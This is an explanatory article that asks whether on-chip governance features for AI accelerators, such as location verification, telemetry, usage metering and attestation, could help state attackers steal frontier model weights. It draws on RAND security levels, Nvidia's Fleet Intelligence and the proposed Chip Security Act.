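# Do on-chip governance features open new routes for stealing AI model weights?

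## Model weights, state attackers and the features proposed for AI chips

On-chip governance features are functions in or around an AI chip that let an outside party, usually a government or the chip's manufacturer, check or limit what the owner does with it. The chips are accelerators, which are built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early and detailed case for these features, mainly as a way to enforce US export controls. A chip that reached a forbidden buyer could stop working, or work only within limits.

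The same accelerators hold the most valuable AI models while those models run. Code, keys and network links added for a regulator would therefore sit close to models that foreign intelligence services want to copy. The worry is that these additions would also help an attacker steal the models.

### What the weights are and where they lie

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them step by step until the model performs well, and running the model is then mostly a matter of multiplying inputs by them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from a US research organisation with long ties to national security work, explains that the weights are the main target for thieves because they hold the results of all the expensive steps in one digital object. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini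 Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, computers and the model's architecture, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, so an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network, makes copying them slow and visible. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, takes about four and a half hours to send over a link of one gigabit per second, but about 185 days if the link is capped at one megabit per second. RAND included a hardware-enforced egress limit among its measures against state attackers, though its experts disagreed strongly about it. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would badly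 hamper legitimate work.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit across a network. On ordinary hardware it can't protect them during computation, because the processor needs the unencrypted numbers. When a server loads a model, the weights usually pass from storage through the memory of the host, the ordinary computer that the accelerators plug into, to the accelerator's own memory, where they stay while the model runs. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so operators spread it over many. The links between these chips carry intermediate results and, during training, updates to the weights. Host memory, accelerator memory and those links are the three places where an intruder might find unencrypted data.

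*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, proposes a design to reduce that exposure. The weights arrive encrypted, only the accelerator decrypts them, and it encrypts them again before exporting anything the host could read. The compute cores and the accelerator's memory still hold unencrypted data, so the draft includes physical tamper protection for both. The accelerator would then be the only place where software must handle unencrypted weights, and some of the proposed governance features would run there.

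### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most people in this field now use the terms from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined five levels of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given security level should probably hold off the attacker of the same number, though for SL5 RAND says only that this is a plausible claim. The table gives each attacker's rough resources and some of the protections RAND adds at each level.

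| Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Some protections at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: multifactor login, access logs, commercial security tools |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, encryption keys in a key management system |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access | SL3: software interfaces that resist copying, insider-threat program, two independent security layers |
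| OC4, ordinary operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: protected computation where available, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of the public | SL5: weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

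RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. Either kind could plausibly target a frontier laboratory's weights.

RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to gain access to weights, in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It included a vector if it found real attacks that used it, if most of the experts who commented judged it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the three weaker kinds of attacker but feasible for states.

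None of the entries mentions on-chip governance, but several would cover a badly built governance feature: backdoors in products, less secure alternative access schemes, access to secret material that undermines a protocol, and attacks through the equipment or vendors that an organisation relies on. The features would therefore probably not create a new category of theft, but they could add instances of existing categories in a part of the system that laboratories otherwise try to keep minimal.

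### How close laboratories are to resisting a state

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. In 2026 a different RAND team was more hopeful about one narrow case. Its report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, describes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, with one-way data links and formally verified components, and the team thinks builders could start with proven technology. Because the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, the team recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Thiergart and colleagues aim more broadly for frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

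The laboratories are well short of that. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below (cited in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. Attackers with far fewer resources than a state can also get partway in. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that in July the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts.

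Chip features therefore become a greater concern as a laboratory's security improves. Against a laboratory at SL3, a capable state probably has easier ways in than a flaw in a location-checking routine, so the routine would only slightly change its odds of stealing the weights. At SL4, RAND wants the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could try to get in or get data out, to be small enough for people to review and test comprehensively. Every additional function in the accelerator adds to that work, even if nobody ever finds a bug in it.

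### Leaks, thefts and distillation

As of early December 2026, no state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with researchers, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a new model. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state or to a weakness in a chip.

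The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none took place. RAND noted that most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, and a state that runs a stolen model privately has no reason to announce it.

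Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is different from stealing weights, although news coverage often conflates the two. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the advisory, the companies sent ordinary requests through paid subscriptions, cloud providers and resellers that hid where the requests came from.

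That account does not involve copied weights. Distillers must still train their own model, which may be a very good imitation, whereas someone who steals weights gets the original. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors, so a count of "model theft" that follows its list will mix the two. The difference is decisive for on-chip governance because distillers use the service that a company offers to its customers, so a flaw in an accelerator's firmware would give them nothing they need. The agencies' remedies (spotting suspicious accounts, subtly altering answers, sharing intelligence) don't involve chips either. Evidence of large-scale distillation shows that Chinese companies badly want these models' capabilities, but not that anyone has broken into the machines that run them.

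### Firmware, roots of trust, signing keys and TEEs

Four pieces of security machinery recur in nearly every governance proposal.

Firmware is the software that starts and runs a chip or device, beneath the operating system. Accelerators have their own firmware, as do the server's network cards and its management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely even when it is switched off. Firmware matters to a weight thief because it runs below the programs that look for intruders, and because an accelerator's firmware controls the hardware that holds the decrypted weights. Manufacturers update firmware throughout a product's life, and a malicious change would arrive through the same channel as a repair.

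A root of trust is the small part of a chip, including its built-in keys, that all later security checks depend on. When the chip powers on, this part checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That piece checks the next, and so on up to the software that does the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes one design that stores its public keys in memory that the factory sets permanently. This stops an attacker from swapping the keys, but it also makes it hard for the manufacturer to fix a mistake in that memory once the chip has shipped.

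A signing key is a secret number used to mark a message or firmware update as genuine. Anyone can check the mark with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to make one. The manufacturer holds keys that sign firmware for a whole product line, and a thief could use one to make hostile firmware look legitimate. Each accelerator can also hold its own key for signing reports about itself, which a thief could use to make another device pass as that chip. Both kinds of key are typically a few dozen bytes long, so an egress limit that would hold back terabytes of weights for months would not stop a key from leaving.

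A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. In a paper on running AI models confidentially, Pattern Labs and Anthropic rely on TEEs to isolate computation and memory in hardware and to prove cryptographically which workload is running. In confidential computing mode, accelerators also work as part of a TEE and encrypt the data passing to and from them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing on accelerators was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 they thought it was not yet ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues point out that in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checking still depend on a TEE in the host's processor. They also note that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise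 to resist. Researchers have also broken several TEEs.

### The four features

Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is, usually by timing the chip's signed replies to a server at a known place. Because a reply can't travel faster than light, the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Lawmakers behind the US Chip Security Act want checks of this general kind for exported accelerators.

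Usage metering means recording how much computation a chip performs, or what kind. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips for debugging, but that these counters are a poor defence against an owner who wants to cheat because firmware interfaces expose them.

Telemetry is operating data that a machine reports about itself, such as power, temperature and load. A host agent, a program on the server that holds the accelerator, typically collects this data and sends it out, as in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service.

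In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party a signed report that proves the chip's identity and what software it is running. A regulator can use the report to check on a customer, and a laboratory can use it to check a rented machine before sending any weights there.

### Who counts as the adversary

On-chip export enforcement is designed for chip owners who may try to defeat it. CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round an on-chip mechanism, and its example is a company evading regulations. Such an owner has the machine in its own building and unlimited time with it, so the design has to rely on keys the owner can't read and licences it can't forge. CNAS sketched a security module that would stop the chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.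 When someone finds a flaw, users would have to install the fix to keep using the chip.

Weight security aims to protect the owner of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators that hold critical weights to run only tested and signed code, on a network with no external connections. At SL5, RAND also strictly limits who may supply software and hardware, and prohibits any alternative way of recovering keys. To a laboratory working to these standards, an on-chip module that is controlled by a remote regulator and accepts updates the laboratory can't refuse looks much like the threats it is trying to keep out.

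The two camps can't ignore each other, because they deal with the same chips. CNAS wanted its module on all high-performance data-center AI chips. A laboratory in California buys from much the same product lines as a trader whom officials suspect of smuggling, and a chip has one root of trust whichever of them owns it.

The opposition is not total. Both camps need hardware that resists tampering and reports that nobody can forge. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, observe that encrypting the links between accelerators could let a verifier confirm how a cluster is put together and also help keep intruders away from the weights. CNAS argued that governance needs neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, since a user can prove a claim about a chip without handing over sensitive data. That may be right as a matter of design.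 But CNAS also conceded that the commercial versions of these technologies were not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and O'Gara and colleagues still count leakage of owners' confidential data among the open problems. Whether a feature helps a thief depends on its details, and five questions bring out the ones that matter:

1. Does it add code that can reach the weights? A host agent that only reads temperatures is a long way from firmware running inside the accelerator, where the weights lie decrypted.
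2. Does it add a connection out of the machine? Even a tiny signed reply needs a path, and on an isolated network that path would be a new opening.
3. Does it create a secret worth stealing? A key that vouches for every chip in a product line would justify a far larger operation than a key that vouches for one.
4. Does it give an outsider power over the machine? The outsider may be honest and still suffer a break-in, or a government may compel it. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil.
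5. Does it produce information useful to a thief? Locations, firmware versions and load patterns could tell an intelligence service which building to target and when. They might also reveal something about how a laboratory trains its models, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, stress that valuable know-how of that sort can leak through very small channels, down to a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

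## Location verification

Location verification is the closest of the four features to becoming law, and an Nvidia tool with a related purpose already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The check only requires the chip to send a short signed reply that arrives quickly. Most of the risk to weights comes from the program that carries the reply, the key that signs it and the records kept afterwards.

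### From a delay to a distance

The usual method relies on landmarks, which are servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took. The number has to be new each time, or an owner could record one reply and play it back after moving the chip.

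The delay limits the distance because no signal outruns light. Let d be the distance between landmark and chip, t the measured delay and v the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The signal covers d twice within t, so

d ≤ v × t / 2

If the reply arrives after a 10-millisecond round trip, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km per second. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore corresponds to 150 km in a vacuum, or 100 km in fibre. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gives 200 km per millisecond because its formula uses the one-way time.

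The reply time sets only a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, because a crowded network can delay a nearby chip's reply. An early reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a late one proves little. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around the landmark, and measurements from several landmarks narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe a refinement by Abdou and others that starts from the owner's claimed location and calculates, for each landmark, how far the chip could be from that location in every direction.

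A higher v makes the test harder to cheat but easier for an honest chip to fail. At the vacuum speed nobody can beat the limit, even with a radio or satellite link, but the circle is 50% wider than at fibre speed, so an honest chip needs a very fast reply to show that it is outside a forbidden country. IAPS experimented with real network timings and thought that honest chips might fail such a test in more than half of cases. Internet traffic takes detours, which slow the replies. In one IAPS example, a packet from Moscow to New York passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. A round trip along that path takes at least 110 milliseconds, and at the vacuum speed that delay would allow the chip to be almost anywhere on Earth.

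How fast a reply must be depends on the distance between the landmark and the place it needs to exclude. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul can exclude Qingdao if the reply returns within 4 milliseconds, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds. The measured delay also includes the time the chip spends on signing. Counting the whole delay as travel time makes the circle of possible locations too big but keeps the limit valid. Subtracting an allowance for signing makes the circle smaller, but the verifier then has to be sure that no owner can produce the signature faster than the allowance.

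IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and on how many landmarks are nearby. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data center, and researchers have faked them for about $200. O'Gara and colleagues also mention timing replies over satellite links, though chip owners would probably have to install antennas.

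For export enforcement, a coarse location may be enough. IAPS considers it easier to show that a chip isn't in a restricted country than to find a chip that could be anywhere. In 2024 it thought that a software-only check of the easier kind was probably worth adding as soon as possible, for less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It ranks timed checks above inventory software, video inspections and other ways of locating a chip, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads from timed checks. But it calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates timed checks as highly feasible within two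 to four years, but low in precision.

### The key on the chip

Response times can verify a chip's location only if the verifier is sure which device replied. Otherwise, an owner could leave any small computer at the approved site to answer promptly and ship the accelerators elsewhere. The signing key prevents this as long as it stays inside the chip.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, Tee and Happel (2026) doubt that current location verification schemes are secure. These schemes use keys from Nvidia's confidential computing system, which Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. Such a person might be able to extract the key with specialist laboratory equipment, and smugglers would have both the chip and as much time as they like. Tee and Happel did not extract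 a key themselves, but cite earlier academic work on getting secrets out of chips.

Someone who stole a chip's location key could sign replies from the approved site while the chip ran somewhere else, giving the regulator a false location. The key would not help anyone steal model weights, because it signs messages and decrypts nothing, and neither the weights in the accelerator's memory nor the encrypted copies on disk depend on it. The person best placed to extract it is the chip's owner, who already controls the machine. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a laboratory's weights would gain nothing from making the laboratory's chips appear to be in another country.

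Location verification could open a new route to weight theft if the key that signs location replies also vouches for the chip in remote attestation. Anyone who obtained that key could make another device pass as a genuine, protected accelerator, and a laboratory that trusted the report might send its weights there. The schemes that Tee and Happel describe rely on the confidential computing keys. A separate location key would limit the damage if it leaked, although someone who can extract one key from the chip can perhaps extract the other. Location rules might also give smugglers a reason to pay for key extraction, and weight thieves could benefit from the techniques, but this is an untested guess about incentives.

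### Identifying a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose instead to recognise a chip by its manufacturing irregularities, which a suitable program can reveal. In their program, a GPU's many processors race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. Before sale, the manufacturer or regulator would run the program on each chip and store the results. After sale, a server would ask the chip to run it again and compare the new results with the stored ones. Each request would include a new seed, a number that changes which parts of the chip race and when, so that a recorded answer could not be reused.

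The test used 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators rented through a cloud provider, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval lower bound of 98.5%.

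These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample. If the single-check error rate stayed at 1.2% in a fleet of 100,000 chips, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200. The rate would probably rise, because a larger fleet would contain more chips that resemble one another. Tee and Happel call for larger trials and for tests of whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, ageing and temperature changes. Researchers also need to show that a cheater cannot simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place.

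Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the delays used to measure distance. If the run time were uncertain by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would be uncertain by 4,350 km at the speed of light. An owner who found a way to run the program slightly faster could hide a move across a continent. The fingerprint may therefore work better as an occasional proof of identity than as the timed reply to a landmark.

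Fingerprints would remove one target for thieves, the key on the chip, but would create another, the stored record of expected answers. Tee and Happel suggest keeping a stock of different fingerprinting programs, some of them unseen, so that a cheater could never prepare for the next one. An outside party would then be sending unfamiliar code to run on the accelerators that hold a laboratory's weights, a security problem that Tee and Happel do not discuss. Thiergart and colleagues want such accelerators to run only tested and signed code. The laboratory could review each program first, but the programs would then no longer come as a surprise.

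### Fleet Intelligence

The tool that customers use today works quite differently from the timed check. In December 2025, Nvidia first described what became Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for data center operators to monitor their own GPUs. Nvidia said that the tool could not modify a GPU's configuration, and that Nvidia GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

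On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, audits them. Nvidia said the service already covered over 100,000 data-center GPUs, and that it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that products were where they should be. A laboratory that rents capacity from one of these neoclouds may therefore run its weights on a machine with the host agent installed, even if it has never dealt with Nvidia directly.

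According to the *Architecture* page in Nvidia's documentation for the agent, it gets GPU data through Nvidia's driver and management software, and reads the state of the server's CPU, memory, disks, network and operating system. The GPU readings include power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and the health of the links between chips. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and collects only machine telemetry and state data. Nvidia does not list weights, prompts or model outputs among the data collected, although utilisation data can reveal something about the work a machine is doing.

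The agent sends this stream to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer sees it on a dashboard. On newer GPUs, the agent also sends signed measurements of the chip's configuration, daily or on request, to an Nvidia attestation service that returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data across customers for models that predict failures. For sites with no network access, Nvidia's *Usage* guide describes an offline mode in which the agent writes its data to files.

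Installing or upgrading the agent requires root, the account with full control of the operating system, and operators following the guide run its commands with the same privileges. When an operator enrols a server, the agent exchanges a key for a token, which it stores on that server and uses to authenticate what it sends. The agent's local interface is closed to the network by default, but an operator can open it to other monitoring tools over unencrypted HTTP. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. But the installation also adds a management package that Nvidia labels proprietary, which makes a complete audit harder.

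According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* instructions, the tool's attestation works only on the Blackwell generation and newer, and only on systems outside confidential computing mode. That mode keeps the host from reading what the accelerator holds, so the tool's strongest evidence about a chip is available only where a compromised host could do the most harm to the weights. A careful laboratory would use confidential computing mode and lose that evidence. It could still get attestation reports through the confidential computing system itself, but it would have to run two systems.

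Fleet Intelligence is also weak evidence of location, at least as Nvidia documents it. The *Usage* guide describes no timed challenge from a landmark, and its "compute zone" is an optional label that the operator types in when enrolling a machine. Data arriving from a server does usually give some idea of the server's location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, and Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. An operator can also withdraw a machine with a single command. This weakens enforcement, although IAPS pointed out that a chip that stops reporting is itself a reason to investigate. It also helps weight security, because the server's owner can remove the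 agent if someone finds a flaw in it.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Foster is a cosponsor. Before its introduction, Foster had told Reuters about a plan for rules to track chips after sale and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act no longer requires a start-up lock. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The group says the Act forbids such mechanisms, but the quoted words only mean that the Act doesn't require them, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

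The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The vote is usually given as 42–0, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

The committee's text allows several methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. The options include periodic on-site audits or inventories, certifications by the company, and timed replies to a server. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, and one would be enough. It would have a year from enactment to impose the rule, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It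 could require only techniques that are feasible at enactment. Within the same year, the department would also have to order companies to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including cases of suspected tampering.

The department would have two years to assess tougher mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so Rehman estimates that they might arrive about four years after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so owners could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive.

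The mandate covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not accelerators that stay in the United States. It would directly affect laboratories that use data centers abroad. Its effect on data centers in the United States would depend on how Nvidia complied. If Nvidia used new firmware, it would probably ship much the same firmware to American customers, since maintaining two versions costs money. If it used an optional host program or audits, laboratories would not need to change anything in the United States.

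In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

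Foster is a sponsor recalling private conversations, so this account is weak evidence on its own. It is consistent with what Nvidia has since announced about Fleet Intelligence, and CSET also judged timed checks feasible. But a feasible feature could still weaken weight security, and the public debate has barely addressed that risk.

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that it would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's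 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and that House and Senate leaders had already decided to include the three chip bills.

### Host agents, firmware checks and inspections

If the Act passes, the choice of verification method will matter more to laboratories than the mandate itself. Commerce could accept a host agent like Fleet Intelligence, a timed check in the accelerator's firmware, or an inspector's visit. The answers to the five questions about code, connections, secrets, outside power and information differ greatly between these methods.

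| Question | Host agent | Timed check in firmware | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that can reach the weights? | Runs on the host, through which weights may pass unencrypted | Runs inside the accelerator, though it can be very small | None |
| New connection out? | A steady stream to an outside cloud, or files in offline mode | A two-way path to landmarks, for short messages | None |
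| Secret worth stealing? | The reporting token; the vendor's keys for signing software | The chip's location key; the vendor's keys for signing firmware | No digital secret |
| Power for an outsider? | The vendor supplies updates, but the operator can remove the agent | The vendor supplies firmware; more power if the chip's operation depends on the result | Inspectors enter the building |
| Useful information for a thief? | Load, faults, software versions, site labels | Rough location and times of replies | Site layout, serial numbers and quantities |

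The host agent's job is harmless, but operators install it as root, so a hostile replacement would have full control of the host. Outside confidential computing mode, the replacement could read weights as they pass through the host's memory. The same is true of any other program installed as root, and a rented server already has many of these. Fleet Intelligence also comes from a vendor whose driver the server has to trust anyway. It probably adds little risk at an ordinary neocloud, and more at a laboratory that is trying to minimize its trusted software.

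A location check in firmware runs beside the decrypted weights, where a flaw in its code would be serious even in confidential computing mode. The amount of code depends on the design. An accelerator that supports attestation can already sign a report about itself, and the Action Fund argues that timed checks would build on such existing security features. If so, the chip might need almost nothing new. A dedicated security module of the kind CNAS sketched, with licences that expire, would add far more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to a tamper-resistant governance processor on the chip would take less than a year. It also notes that a strong governance processor would make location checks unnecessary, because a regulator could enforce rules wherever the chip was.

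For the most secure sites, the network path may be a bigger obstacle to location verification than the code. A timed check needs a challenge to go in and a reply to come out within milliseconds. The one-way data links at the inference sites RAND described in 2026 can't carry this exchange, and neither can a network with no external connections. An operator would have to open a two-way channel to prove where the building is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points to on-site audits as the option for these isolated data centers.

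Inspections require no changes to the machines, but they bring people into the building. RAND's list of ways to reach weights includes bribery, and a hostile inspector beside a server has opportunities that a remote attacker lacks. But inspectors need only count chips and read serial numbers, and the laboratory can escort them and keep the servers' consoles locked. CSET expects timed checks to become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, and prefers to keep inspectors for suspicious cases. For the few sites that hold frontier weights, though, the extra cost of sending an inspector is trivial compared with the value of the weights.

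### A list of where the chips are

Each of these methods produces a record, which may interest a thief more than the check itself. IAPS suggested pairing timed checks with a central registry that could hold each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location. CSET wants a single entity to be responsible for knowing the intended location of every chip, even after resale, and recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Under the committee's version of the Act, Commerce could keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

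IAPS counted it as a benefit that regulators could use location data to spot large clusters, which might mean that somebody is training a model, and to notice when chips move. An intelligence service with a copy of the registry could do the same. It could learn which company's chips are in which building, their number and generation, and when a new cluster fills up. If the registry also held the firmware versions that Fleet Intelligence collects, the service could see which sites were slow to install security fixes. This information would not give the service access to a machine, but it would help the service choose a target and plan an operation.

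How much a location registry would help an attacker depends on the site. The largest data centers draw hundreds of megawatts and are hard to hide, so a capable state probably knows where they are. A smaller site in a third country, where a laboratory rents capacity under someone else's name, may be much less visible, and the useful part of its entry would be the link between the laboratory and the building. Operators already keep lists like this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft, so location data can also protect owners. A government registry would combine many owners' lists and put them under someone else's control.

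The timing data alone would be of little use to a thief, since it places a chip only within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* counts it as an advantage that the method does not reveal exact locations or the data that the chips process. The risk comes from the exact addresses that a registry would store with the timings, which an export rule doesn't always need. To show whether a chip has gone to a restricted country, the server could store a dated yes or no for each chip, and the owner could keep the address until an inspector had a reason to ask for it.

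## Usage metering and telemetry

A location check needs only a short signed reply, but a usage meter has to record details of the chip's work, which can reveal facts about the model. How much they reveal depends on how detailed the readings are and who receives them.

Metering appeals to regulators because they currently rely on developers' own reports of how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check developers' figures.

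### What a meter would count, and where

O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities a chip could record. Energy and clock cycles show how hard the hardware is working. Traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, indicates that a model is spread over many chips. Traffic over PCIe, which connects the chip to its host computer, rises when a developer loads data or saves copies of a model during training. The chip would send signed totals to a regulator or auditor.

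Ansari compares three places to put the counter. The cheapest option reuses the H100's debugging counters, but Ansari would trust them only for domestic rules that cloud providers are willing to follow.

The researcher James Petrie has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and it disables an essential circuit when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Each block needs only a count and a licence, so a flaw in one might stop the chip or let an owner exceed the limit but would be unlikely to expose weights.

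Petrie and colleagues have also proposed FlexHEG, a design that adds a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor every instruction and every transfer to and from the accelerator. This processor could support much more detailed claims, such as which data a developer used for training. Weights would pass through it on their way to the accelerator, so a flaw there would be far more useful to a thief. But the processor would also encrypt whatever leaves the accelerator.

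Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in use have it.

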